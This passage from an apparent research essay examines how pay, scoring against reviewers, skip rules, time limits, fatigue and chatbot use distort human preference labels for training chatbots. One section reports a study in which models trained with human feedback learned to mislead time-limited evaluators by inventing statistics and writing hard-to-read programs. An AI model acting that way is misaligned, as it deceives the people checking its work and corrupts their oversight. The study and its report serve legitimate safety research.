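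Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) varied both pay and instructions in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*. They asked 307 people on Prolific to label 100 photographs of building entrances as barrier-free or not. One group used a broad standard that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without another person's help. Another had detailed rules that prohibited steps, allowed a doorstep of up to 2 cm and required a handrail on every ramp. A third had an incomplete version of these rules. About half of the participants could earn £3 on top of a £4.50 base payment if at least eight of ten randomly chosen labels were correct.

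People who could earn the bonus spent 27% longer on each image but were only slightly more accurate, at 80.1% compared with 78.2%. The bonus made a statistically significant difference to accuracy only among people with the detailed rules, who reached 86.7% with it. Instructions had a larger effect, with average accuracy of 85.6% for the detailed rules, 76.8% for the incomplete rules and 74.9% for the broad standard. The bonus apparently made people try harder, but the extra effort helped little unless they also knew what the client wanted.

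Instructions also affected people's chances of winning the bonus. A person with the average accuracy of the detailed-rules group had about an 84% chance of getting eight out of ten right, compared with about 52% for someone with the average accuracy of the broad-standard group. Some of this difference came from the marking rather than effort, because the researchers marked all the labels by the detailed rules. Someone in the broad-standard group who thought a gentle ramp without a handrail was accessible would have lost marks under a rule they had never seen.

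Laux and colleagues reply that differing interpretations are not desirable for accessibility, and that they based their rules on German building codes. They accept that detailed rules can do harm where varied views are valuable. That risk applies to preference labels when the client wants to learn what people like, but not when it wants raters to apply its own policy.

### Penalties for disagreement

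Clients can also base pay on agreement between workers, without knowing the right answer in advance. *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) tested this and other incentives on a content-analysis task in an online labour market. According to *Epistemic Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Horton and Shaw), some workers could gain money for accuracy or agreement, while others could lose money for inaccuracy or disagreement. The study also tested contests, promises of future work and reminders to do a good job.

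According to the researchers' summary in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), two methods clearly outperformed the others. One was a financial penalty for disagreeing with other workers. The other was Bayesian truth serum, in which people give their own answer and predict what others will say, and answers score higher if they prove more common than predicted. Social and psychological appeals had no measurable effect on performance. Rewarding agreement was less effective than penalising disagreement, perhaps because people work harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

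Both successful methods combined money with a reason to think about other people's answers. This makes sense for a task with correct answers, because if most people find the right answer when they look carefully, a worker who wants to match them should look carefully too. But in preference labelling, a rater may read both responses carefully and still hold a minority view. A penalty for disagreement then gives the rater a reason to hide that view. The experiment is good evidence that such penalties can improve accuracy, but it can't show whether they would make preference labels more honest.

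### Pay per task and pay per hour

A rater paid a fixed fee per task earns more per hour by working faster. Hourly pay removes that incentive but doesn't directly reward care, and a contractor may still add speed targets like those at the Indian annotation company.

In an IBM study, *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks*, Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues (2025) followed two groups of annotators for about a year. The annotators wrote conversations with a chatbot that based its replies on documents it retrieved, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They also looked for better source passages and corrected the chatbot's replies, so this was not preference labelling. Seven annotators worked for IBM for hourly pay. The other 40 worked through an annotation company and earned a fee for each accepted conversation.

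In the main phase, the hourly group's conversations averaged 7.6 exchanges and 7.0 corrected replies, compared with 4.2 and 3.0 for the other group. The hourly annotators spent 60 to 75 minutes on each conversation, and the others spent 30 to 45. Reviewers accepted 87% of the hourly group's conversations and 69% of the other group's, even though the annotation company had already rejected 309 of its own annotators' 800 conversations. However, the reviewers were the hourly annotators themselves, who may have favoured work that resembled their own.

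The difference may have causes other than hourly pay. Most of the hourly annotators also had more experience, and they could message the researchers directly, while the others had to communicate through an intermediary. In the pilot phase, the two groups had produced similar work, averaging 3.7 and 4.0 exchanges and 1.5 and 1.1 corrections. The difference appeared after the researchers asked for more complex conversations. They explained the changes to the hourly group in meetings and sent the other group revised instructions.

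This suggests that direct feedback mattered a good deal. Pay may have started to matter at the same point, because complex conversations took much longer to write and the fee presumably didn't rise with their length. Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to feedback but acknowledge that pay may have contributed. A clearer test would be to pay members of the same team by different methods.

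### Effort on pairs with no correct answer

The condition that Ho and colleagues identified helps us judge how far these results apply to preference labels. Sometimes more effort would clearly produce a better label. For example, Anthropic's raters could have caught the broken web links by clicking on them. A client could use a pair with a broken link as a gold question and pay a bonus to raters who noticed it. The results from proofreading and image labelling probably apply fairly well to faults like this.

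Pay based on matching an expert's label rewards care least on close pairs, which probably also take the most effort to judge. If two competent answers differ only in tone, closer reading may reveal nothing more. When careful people, including the expert, would split evenly, a careful rater matches the expert no more often than one who flips a coin. If they would split 73 to 27, going from coin flips to full care raises the match rate by 11 percentage points. With a split of 95 to 5, it rises by about 40.

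Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using only clear pairs, both as gold questions and to measure accuracy, so they did not test how well the raters who passed would judge close pairs.

Gold questions could still encourage care on close pairs if raters can't tell which questions are gold, since they would then have to read everything. This is a good reason to make gold questions look like the rest. But raters may be able to recognize them from the answers. A client needs gold questions where one answer is clearly better, so a rater who notices that two answers are nearly equal can infer that the pair is probably not gold and guess quickly with little risk.

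## How scoring draws raters towards the expected answer

Even a rater who reads every pair carefully may have a reason not to report their own preference. Suppose a rater compares two answers about fixing a leaking tap and prefers the shorter one, but expects a reviewer to prefer the longer one. Choosing the longer answer takes no extra effort and may protect the rater's score. If the rater chooses it, the preference label reflects their prediction of the reviewer's preference instead of their own.

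### When a truthful answer pays

A short theoretical calculation gives the point at which a rater does better by predicting the scorer's choice than by answering truthfully. The scorer is whoever decides what counts as a match, such as a reviewer, the client or the majority of other raters. Let m be the rater's estimate of the probability that the scorer prefers the answer that the rater thinks is worse, and suppose that m is above one half. Let L be the rater's loss from a mismatch. Let h be the value the rater puts on answering truthfully, perhaps out of conscience or because they want some influence over how the chatbot behaves.

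A rater who tells the truth gains h but has a probability m of paying L. A rater who gives the expected answer forgoes h and has a probability 1 − m of paying L. Honesty is the better choice only if

h − mL > −(1 − m)L

which simplifies to

h > L(2m − 1)

If a mismatch with the scorer costs a rater $5 and the rater thinks the scorer is 60% likely to prefer the other answer, the rater will report their real preference only if honesty is worth more than $1 to them. At 90%, it has to be worth more than $4. At 50%, the rater can't predict the scorer's choice, so misreporting their preference gains them nothing.

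The cost L depends on how often the scorer checks labels. If it checks only one in ten, the average cost of a mismatch falls from $5 to 50 cents, and the two bars fall to 10 and 40 cents. L also depends on the rater's current score. Under a rule that removes raters below 75% agreement, one more mismatch matters much more to a rater at 76% than to one at 95%. Raters with unusual tastes are more likely to be close to the cut-off, so they have the strongest reason to hide those tastes.

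On factual tasks, m is usually below one half, because a worker who is sure that a picture shows a cat expects the scorer to see one too. Penalties for disagreement then favour the honest answer.

### Shared beliefs about what reviewers like

The effect on a whole dataset depends on whether raters expect reviewers to favour the same kind of answer. Suppose that 73 of 100 raters prefer the shorter answer, but all 100 believe that reviewers like long answers. A label that doesn't match the reviewer's costs a rater $5, and h, the dollar value a rater places on reporting their own preference, is spread evenly among the 73 from nothing to $5. If the raters are 60% sure of what reviewers like, a fifth of the 73 switch to the longer answer, and 58 of the 100 labels still favour the shorter one. If they are 90% sure, four-fifths switch, and only 15 labels favour the shorter answer. The majority reverses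 once their confidence passes about 66%.

Now suppose that half of the raters expect reviewers to like long answers and half expect them to like short ones, and that everyone is 90% sure. Many of the switches cancel out, and 55 labels favour the shorter answer. Divided beliefs move the labels towards an even split, much as random error does, whereas a shared belief biases them systematically.

When raters are scored against the majority of other raters, a false belief about the expected answer can become true because raters act on it. In the example where everyone was 90% sure, 85 of the 100 raters chose the longer answer. If the client compares each rater with the majority of five others, a rater who picks the longer answer will match about 97% of the time. These scores seem to confirm the raters' belief and give them more reason to act on it next time, although only 27 of the 100 prefer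 the longer answer.

### Guessing what the client wants

Researchers have observed workers trying to work out what a client wants, mostly on tasks other than preference labelling. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) did several weeks of fieldwork at annotation companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia in mid-2019 and conducted 24 interviews with workers, managers and engineers. The workers labelled images and video for computer vision. When asked what quality meant, people at both companies, and managers at others, said in various ways that it meant doing what the client expects.

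Workers on one project in Buenos Aires had to guess what answers the client expected. The potential client had asked several companies to count and classify the vehicles in video footage of a petrol station, and planned to give a contract to the best team. It had not specified any categories, and the workers could not decide whether an SUV was a car or whether ambulances needed their own category. A quality analyst explained that they tried to guess what the client would value most. The client had given them no labels to match, so the hope of a contract was apparently enough to make them guess.

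A reviewer on the same team recalled being certain of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client corrected it. She then decided that she had been wrong all along. In the calculation, by contrast, raters keep their own opinion and hide it. If a rater comes to share the client's view, the label is truthful, and no value placed on honesty will restore the earlier opinion.

Miceli and colleagues found this kind of acceptance more often than reluctant compliance. In Sofia, a client wanted workers to sort photographs of faces by sex, age group and one of seven ethnic labels. The worker who managed the project said it was easy and that nobody had asked him a question about it. But the interviews there were in English, which many workers spoke with difficulty, and the company had suggested whom to interview. Some workers may have had doubts that they couldn't or didn't want to express.

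### What a mismatch costs

Annotators at companies in India lost time when their labels didn't match what checkers expected. Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, interviewed 25 annotators, ten industry experts and 12 practitioners who relied on labelled data, between December 2020 and July 2021. Most of the annotators labelled images for self-driving cars. A quality analyst checked every file, a senior analyst checked a sample, and a project manager made a final check, by which point accuracy was usually around 98%. Annotators had to redo whatever the checkers rejected, and this work didn't count towards their daily target. One annotator's target had risen to 65 images. At 65 images per eight-hour day, redoing 20 would take about two and a half hours.

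Clients could judge accuracy by a standard they had not yet explained. One annotator told Wang and colleagues that a client had rejected labels for roadside grass because his team had not separated dry grass from gravel, though the original guideline had not asked for this. He objected that the distinction sometimes made no difference, because a car would never get near grass behind a fence, but this came across as laziness and changed nothing. After a rejection like that, an annotator has good reason to look for other distinctions that the client might want but has not mentioned.

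Workers on open platforms can lose their whole income. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied three platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Buenos Aires between 2019 and 2021. They analysed 210 instruction documents and drew on 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients. Some of the interviews also appear in the earlier study, so the two are not fully independent.

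The Venezuelan workers earned about $20 a week on average, and reported a national minimum wage of about $1 a month. Suppose a mismatch adds one percentage point to the risk of a ban, and a banned worker would need six months to replace the income. The mismatch then costs the worker $5.20 on average, even if the task pays only a few cents. One worker said he lost his account and the money in it despite his high accuracy, and never learned why. Workers who don't know what leads to a ban may reasonably treat any mismatch as dangerous.

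Miceli and Posada reproduce instructions, apparently for a search-rating task, in which the client assured workers that "we value your individual opinion and review each result". The client ended by warning that it would ban judges who gave low-quality responses and would not pay them. It did not explain how a reviewer could tell a low-quality response from an unusual opinion. A cautious worker would presumably give an opinion that the reviewer was likely to share.

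All three platforms used gold questions and repeated some items to check whether a worker gave the same answer twice. According to the workers, the platforms also compared people's answers and treated the most common one as correct. Many of the online groups where workers exchanged advice had guides to help members stay close to the majority. These guides are good evidence that some workers treat matching the majority as a skill to learn, but they may be less common among workers in general, because the researchers found their interviewees through such groups.

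One worker's account of labelling hate speech closely fits the calculation. He said that clients had their own idea of what was hateful and would mark him wrong if he departed from it. His example was a sentence demanding that Latinos be kicked out, which he thought a Latino would count as hateful but the client would not. Miceli and Posada do not report whether he submitted his own answer or the one he expected the client to accept.

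Most of the tasks in their study involved collecting data or sorting images and text into categories. In the task closest to preference labelling, workers chose the better of two lists of search suggestions. Some workers also compared a search engine's results with a competitor's. These comparisons had no factually correct answer, so the majority answer was a weaker guide to quality than it would be for identifying pictures of cats. The study does not include separate results for these comparisons.

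### How raters of chatbot answers learn the client's taste

Developers have described several ways that preference raters learn what the client wants. Coyne notes that OpenAI's researchers answered InstructGPT raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. On an earlier project in 2019, the researchers gave raters about 100 example comparisons they had made themselves. Anthropic's researchers did not select raters by agreement, but they ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases. In Coyne's view, this diluted the raters' judgement with the researchers' own, although he accepts it may have been necessary.

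A client can therefore pass on its taste without scoring anyone, so the effect of a score is hard to isolate. None of these accounts compares the choices of scored raters with those of unscored ones. In their year-long study of people who wrote and corrected chatbot conversations, Rosenthal and colleagues found that closer feedback improved quality but reduced the quantity and diversity of the work. Diversity would be expected to fall if people learn to produce what reviewers accept. However, the annotators weren't choosing between answers, and fewer, longer conversations might be less varied for other reasons.

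Scoring can also hide a fault in the instructions. Coyne suggests that vague instructions may partly explain why raters in published projects often agree so little. Scoring raters on agreement gives them a reason to settle on one interpretation of a word like "harmless". Agreement could rise even if the client had never decided what the word meant. A higher score is therefore poor evidence that raters understand the task better.

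### A client that wants its own standard applied

A client may reply that the whole purpose of training raters is to make them defer. A company that wants warnings in medical answers does not need to know whether a particular rater finds them tedious. If raters are, as Coyne puts it, an extension of the designers, the designers have no reason not to overrule them. Miceli and colleagues found that workers, like managers, generally thought that whoever paid for the labels had the right to decide what they meant.

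The reply is convincing when the client has written down its standard. In the paracetamol example, another person could check the rater's choice against the guidelines. People can also see when a written rule is bad. Miceli and Posada found instructions under which workers could not label a plainly antisemitic image as racist, and they could criticise the client's definition because it was written down.

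Scoring raters against a reviewer's unwritten taste is harder to defend, because raters may guess that taste wrongly. A correction tells a rater which answer the reviewer preferred, but not always why. Suppose a reviewer picks the longer answer three times because it is more complete. The rater may conclude that the reviewer likes length, and on the next pair choose an answer that is long because it repeats itself.

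A client may not be able to tell from scores that a rater is guessing. Suppose the client prefers the longer answer in 70% of pairs. A rater who always picks the longer answer will match the client 70% of the time. Anthropic's researchers and raters agreed only about 63% of the time, so a client with similar raters would score this rater above its average rater, even though the rater knows only that the client often prefers longer answers. The rater's labels would be wrong whenever the client prefers the shorter one, so guessing can produce bad labels even by the client's own standard.

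Clients can't put every standard in writing, however, because no rule settles whether a joke is funny or a condolence message sounds sincere. Example comparisons and a chat room may be sensible ways to teach such standards. A rater who has learned to recognise what the client values, even in unfamiliar cases, is applying the client's standard, whether or not either of them could write it down. The problem is that some raters may learn only a shortcut, such as judging by length, that usually gives the same result.

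A company can reasonably train raters to follow its own taste, but it shouldn't then present their choices as evidence of what people in general prefer. Coyne calls this misattribution, and warns that it can make raters seem responsible for a chatbot's behaviour when the designers are still mostly responsible. Asking raters for their own opinion and then scoring it against the expected one creates the same confusion.

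### Evidence that could tell a rule from a guess

Asking raters to judge the same pair twice can reveal those who have no settled view, but not those who are answering a different question from the one intended. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and that each can answer consistently for months. A rater who always chooses the answer they expect a reviewer to like would also look consistent, even if the two answers swapped places on the screen.

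Pairs are more informative when the rule and the suspected shortcut favour different answers. If the guidelines favour accuracy and raters seem to believe that reviewers like length, a client could include pairs where the shorter answer is the accurate one. This would separate raters who apply the rule, and so choose the shorter answer, from those who guess by length. Pairs that the guidelines do not cover are also useful, because any shared preference in the labels must come from something other than the guidelines, such as the raters' own tastes or their beliefs about reviewers.

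Separating those two causes requires an experiment. A researcher could give four groups of raters the same guidelines and pairs, and score two of the groups on agreement with a reviewer. One scored group and one unscored group would be told that previous reviewers tended to favour thorough answers, and the other two groups that they tended to favour brief ones. Both statements could be true if the researcher had reviewers of each kind.

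Suppose that, on pairs the guidelines do not cover, unscored raters choose the longer answer 52% of the time when told that reviewers like thoroughness and 48% when told that reviewers like brevity. This difference of 4 percentage points is the effect of the information without scoring, perhaps because raters take the reviewers' taste as a sign of quality. If the figures for scored raters are 60% and 40%, the difference is 20 points, and scoring accounts for the other 16. Comparing scored and unscored raters without varying what they are told would be harder to interpret, because scored raters may also read more carefully and honestly change their minds.

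Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had people label the same RLHF data several times under different conditions to find out whether disagreement comes mainly from the answers, the choice of raters or the way the task is set up. Researchers could adapt this design to test whether scoring changes raters' choices by adding a scored and an unscored condition. It would also help to ask raters both which answer they prefer and which they expect the reviewer to choose, although scoring the first question would again draw them towards the expected answer. Some scoring rules are designed to reward truthful answers directly.

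Clients could gather simpler evidence by asking raters to name the guideline behind a choice. A rater applying a rule should be able to point to it, while one guessing may have to invent a reason or admit that the guidelines don't cover the case. Invented reasons can be persuasive, so this is better for finding gaps in the guidelines than for testing honesty.

Workers may be more candid in the guides they write for one another, since these aren't meant for the client. Such guides can help people apply the client's rules by translating its definitions, or help them guess the expected answer by listing answers that have led to bans. In a Spanish guide to a hate-speech task, which Miceli and Posada reproduce in part, a worker promised readers both an explanation of the task and tips for avoiding a ban.

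## Skip rules, time limits and forced choices

Even a rater who is not trying to please a reviewer may be unable to judge which answer is better. The rater may never have studied the subject or may run out of time before checking anything, or the two answers may be equally good or equally bad. Task restrictions matter most in these cases because they can force the rater to choose anyway.

### Raters who may not skip

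Until December 2024, people who rated answers from Google's chatbot Gemini could skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise in its subject, such as coding or maths. These raters worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* reports that they assessed answers for qualities such as truthfulness. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relies on TechCrunch's account of the internal guidance, a new rule barred them from skipping prompts that required specialised knowledge. Instead, they had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they did not know the subject. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or if harmful content required a special consent form.

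One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to improve accuracy by passing the task to someone better. A Google spokesperson told Engadget that the change need not affect Gemini's accuracy, since a rater without subject knowledge can still comment on things like formatting. That is reasonable if raters score formatting and accuracy separately, but a preference label combines everything in one choice. Suppose a rater who knows nothing about drugs compares two answers about whether two medicines are safe to take together. Answer A is correct but plain, and answer B is wrong but neatly laid out. If the rater judges only the parts they understand, they choose B. The rater's note about lacking subject knowledge helps only if the client reads it and removes the label, or gives it less weight, before training the reward model.

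A short calculation with assumed figures shows how much this could matter. Say that one rater in ten can check the medical facts and that these raters choose A 90% of the time. The other nine go by presentation and choose A only 40% of the time. If they skip the pair, every label comes from someone who can check it, and the estimated reward gap is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 in favour of the correct answer. If nobody can skip, the share choosing A is

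0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45

The estimated gap is then about −0.2, so the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher. If the layout had favoured neither answer and the nine had chosen at random, A would have received 54% of the labels. The model would then have ranked the answers correctly, but the estimated gap would have been less than a tenth of its proper size.

The old rule also had weaknesses, since it worked only if raters could tell when they lacked the expertise for a prompt and someone qualified eventually took the prompts they skipped. The published accounts describe ratings of answers rather than choices between two answers, and they don't compare ratings before and after the change. They are good evidence that a large client restricted skipping, but the effect on labels is an inference.

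It is also unclear whether the GlobalLogic ratings trained a reward model. Google told Engadget that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and that, in aggregate, they help it measure how well its systems work. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* quotes a similar statement from September 2025 that extends the denial to Google's models. But preference labels normally affect a chatbot indirectly, through the reward model's scores, so denying a direct impact does not rule out this use. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* mentions reported work on an AI model that would rate AI answers. Such a model could supply rewards during training or replace people in testing.

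### Judging an answer by its tone

A rater who cannot check an answer's content can still judge it by its length, layout and tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested the effect of tone by giving language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then asking people on Prolific to mark the errors in each answer. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The raters reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for authoritative answers. The raters judged cautious answers to have more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found that cautious answers had fewer.

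A separate group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5. More assertive answers tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.68 (1 would be perfect). Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that the cause could run either way, since good answers may sound more confident. The cautious instruction also made the models refuse 24% of requests instead of 3.5%, which could have lowered their scores for reasons unrelated to assertiveness. The researchers excluded refusals when they compared factual errors, so that result is more convincing.

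Carelessness explains little of this. As a check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer written for a different request, and raters scored it below the answer shown with it more than 97% of the time. But they also marked these misplaced answers as less factual, even though being paired with the wrong request doesn't make a statement false. A poor first impression apparently affected their other judgements of the answer. A factual error lowered an answer's overall score much less than a refusal did.

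Raters scored each answer separately, although they saw two at a time, and the study did not compare specialists with non-specialists. The models, such as Llama 2 and Falcon 40B, are now outdated. Readers' trust in a confident tone probably hasn't changed as quickly as the models have, but we can't tell from the 2023 figures how many errors raters miss in answers from current models.

### Shorter timers and unpaid overruns

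Raters who lack time can make little use of their expertise. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites Bloomberg reporting that raters of Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini, sometimes had as little as three minutes for an answer in 2023. Two years later, GlobalLogic rater Rachael Sawyer told The Guardian that she had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, and that the pressure caused panic attacks (reproduced in Casilli, 2025, *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*). According to Futurism, another rater told the newspaper that she felt pressed to work faster while handling material about chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

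Time limits vary between projects. A journalist who rated chatbot answers for Outlier told Nieman Lab that most of her work came in 30-minute blocks, in which she reviewed real chat histories using a rubric. Ten minutes may be plenty for two short replies about a recipe but far too little for two reports on a cancer treatment.

In 2026, the Turkish news site Bianet described the experience of a communications specialist it called Victoria, who worked on a leading AI laboratory's project through a talent broker. Soon after she started, the client sharply reduced the time allowed for each task, and workers received no pay for tasks that ran over. The workforce also tripled. Victoria's billed hours fell from 20 a week to a total of three in her last two weeks. Team leaders rarely answered questions about changing guidelines. Her account illustrates such rules, but it is one person's description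 of AI training work in general and does not show how common they are in preference labelling.

Contractors may have little power to refuse a tight timetable. Silva finds in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* that technology companies affect working conditions through deadlines and pressure on prices. Some contractors earn between 14% and 48% of their revenue from a single client.

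When raters aren't paid for tasks that run over the time limit, they have a strong reason not to check a doubtful claim. Suppose a task pays $4 and has a ten-minute limit, or $24 an hour. After nine minutes, the rater notices a suspicious statistic that would take four minutes to check. If overruns were allowed, the check would take $1.60 worth of time. Under the rule, the rater would also lose the $4 fee, bringing the total to $5.60. Guessing loses the rater nothing unless somebody later marks the guess wrong. Raters will face this choice mostly on long or difficult answers, so the rule encourages guessing where careful judgement is most useful. A lost fee is also harder to replace when tasks are scarce, as they became for Victoria.

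### Mistakes under a time limit

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people with limited time misjudged a model's work. In one task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a passage several thousand words long. A language model had already chosen one answer and written an argument for it. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests.

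The evaluators judged work from models before and after reinforcement learning. For the reading questions, the researchers trained models with two reward models, one trained on human judgements on this task and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | All judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after |
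|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements on this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had flipped a coin, so haste alone cannot explain the result. The trained models had become better at making wrong answers look right, for example by inventing statistics or writing programs that were hard to read. Evaluators on the reading task earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, and on average they used the full three minutes.

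Wen and colleagues had no comparison group without a time limit, so their figures do not show how many of the mistakes the limit caused. Longer limits alone might not be enough, because the reward model for the reading task was trained on data from people with no time limit, and training with it still produced arguments that misled the timed evaluators. The evaluators also judged whether answers were correct, not which ones they preferred. The models had about 7 billion parameters and are far weaker than today's, so the exact error rates are out of date, but three minutes is still too little time for a person to check a model's claim against a long document.

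In a more recent study of preference labelling, *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people on Prolific compared pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs. The text was blurred until participants moved the mouse over it, which let the researchers record what each person read and for how long.

Participants went back to text they had already read in 54% of trials, returning to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials and to the one they rejected in 25%. They rarely skipped the beginning of an answer but often skipped words near the end, especially in the rejected answer. Many seem to have decided partway through and then confirmed their choice. A rater in a hurry may therefore miss a mistake in the last paragraph of an answer that opens well.

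Raters who agreed with one another re-read more often. A second look may improve judgement, in which case a tight time limit would do harm by preventing it. But raters who moved back and forth between the two answers more than once disagreed more often, and slower readers disagreed slightly more. They were probably struggling with answers that were close in quality, which extra time would not necessarily settle. Raters who read fewer of the words were no more likely to disagree, which is somewhat reassuring for clients who set short limits, though raters can also agree because they all missed the same mistake.

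The study did not vary time limits, but its reading speeds suggest when a limit is too short. Each pair of answers averaged 272 words, and participants spent roughly a third of a second on each word, or about a minute and a half per pair. At that speed, two answers of 1,400 words each would take about 15 minutes. Ordinary reading is faster than reading with the mouse, but a ten-minute limit would still leave little time to check anything in answers that long.

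### Fatigue during a session

Raters may also become less careful as a session goes on. In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) studied whether a system could assign tasks better by considering labellers' fatigue and mood. The labellers were simulated, and their tasks included recognising handwritten digits and predicting wine quality. Drawing on research into human performance, Mortágua assumed that fatigue worsened their work by 2% in one set of simulations and 4% in another. Considering fatigue and mood reduced labelling errors. A client with such information could therefore use it, but Mortágua did not measure the loss from fatigue, and none of the tasks involved preferences.

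The careful-or-coin-flip model shows how fatigue could weaken preference labels. Suppose 73% of careful raters prefer answer A, and raters are careful 90% of the time in the morning but only 60% in the evening. The share choosing A falls from 71% to 64%, and the estimated reward gap falls from 0.88 to 0.57. If the client sends out coding prompts in the morning and health prompts in the evening, the reward model will learn weaker preferences about health, even though careful raters' preferences are equally strong in both subjects. Sending the prompts in random order would spread the errors across both subjects.

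If tired raters favour long or confident answers instead of choosing at random, fatigue produces systematic bias. A client could test for this by showing the same pairs to some raters early in a session and to others late, then checking whether the late choices favour longer answers more often than the early ones.

### Asking a chatbot to choose

A rater who is short of time can also ask an AI system to do the work. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. One said that colleagues used AI "all the time". Another admitted using it after losing interest in the work, and lost the job for it. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, told Cox that its contracts forbid using AI and that it removes anyone it catches. These accounts establish that some raters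 use AI on projects meant to improve ChatGPT, but there are too few interviews to estimate how often.

In an earlier study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when asked to summarise medical abstracts. Writing a summary takes much longer than clicking a preference, so those workers may have been more tempted to use one. But chatbots were new then, and many more people use them now.

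Seeing a model's labels can save a worker considerable time, even when the worker still makes the final decision. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people marked the emotions in short texts, first with a model's labels and later without. They took about 50% longer without the labels, and agreement was slightly lower. Only two people took part, and the researchers supplied the labels openly, so this is evidence of how much time a worker might save but doesn't show what workers do in secret.

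When a rater submits a chatbot's choice as their own, the preference label records the chatbot's choice instead of the rater's. The harm depends on how well chatbots predict what people prefer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this with 87 people who compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about the user. On pairs where the person had a clear preference, a language model judge given the same personal information matched that preference only 59.6% of the time. It also chose the personalised answer much more often than the users did, so raters who relied on such a model would push the labels towards personalisation.

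If many raters consult the same chatbot, their labels can share its bias. Suppose 73% of raters prefer answer A, but 30% of all raters, whatever their own preference, copy a chatbot that always picks B for this pair. Only 51% of the labels will then favour A, which reduces the estimated reward gap from 1 to about 0.04. On another pair where 73% prefer A and the chatbot also picks A, the share rises to 81% and the gap to about 1.5. Raters who copy the same chatbot also agree with one another, so they may look reliable.

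A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose at random and sometimes picked the worse answer on purpose. Picking the worse answer saves no time, because the rater has to read both first, and each such label cancels out one from a careful rater. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. That may be true on a project where everyone contributes equally, but not on one where a few people supply most of the labels.

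### When a rater must pick one

Some raters see no difference between two answers even after reading everything. Raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could say that two answers were "about the same", and they did so in 148 of 821 judgements, or 18%. A form with only two choices would have recorded all 148 as preferences. The researchers had selected pairs in which personal information substantially changed the answer, so ties could be more common in ordinary pairs.

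If raters broke ties by flipping a coin, forced choices would add only random error. Suppose that of 100 people comparing a short answer with a long one, 30 prefer the short one, 20 prefer the long one and 50 see no difference. With coin flips, the short answer gets about 55 votes and still wins. But if 40 of the 50 undecided people pick the long answer because it looks like more work, it wins by 60 votes to 40, reversing the three-to-two preference for the short answer among people who saw a difference. The reward model then learns a reward gap of about 0.4 in favour of the long answer.

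Weak preferences cause a milder version of the same problem. Ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged some of their pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". With only 75 repeated judgements, the difference could be chance, and a change to "about the same" presumably counted as a failure to repeat the choice. Still, many slight preferences seem to vary from day to day, and a two-way label gives them the same weight as strong ones.

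Discarding ties does not solve this, because ties are informative. In 100 hypothetical comparisons between answers with and without a friendly greeting, raters call 80 ties, prefer the greeting in 15 and prefer no greeting in five. If the developer keeps only the 20 clear choices, the greeting wins 75% of them and the estimated gap is 1.1. If each tie counts as half a vote for each side, the greeting wins 55% and the gap is 0.2. The second figure better reflects the raters' judgment that a greeting usually makes no difference.

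Forced choices also make indifference look the same as strong disagreement. An even split among 100 people may mean that all of them were indifferent, or that 50 strongly preferred one answer and 50 the other. In both cases, the reward model learns to score the two answers equally. For a contested political question, a developer would presumably want to know which it was.

A preference label also doesn't show when both answers are bad. In an example from De Langis and colleagues, a user who has asked about eating egg yolks then asks whether they are too fatty. One answer compares yolks with butter and then complains that the question is vague. The other calls the yolk "a fairly saturated fat" and recommends moderation. Neither says how much fat an egg contains. A rater may sensibly prefer the second, but the label would be the same if an excellent answer had beaten a good one.

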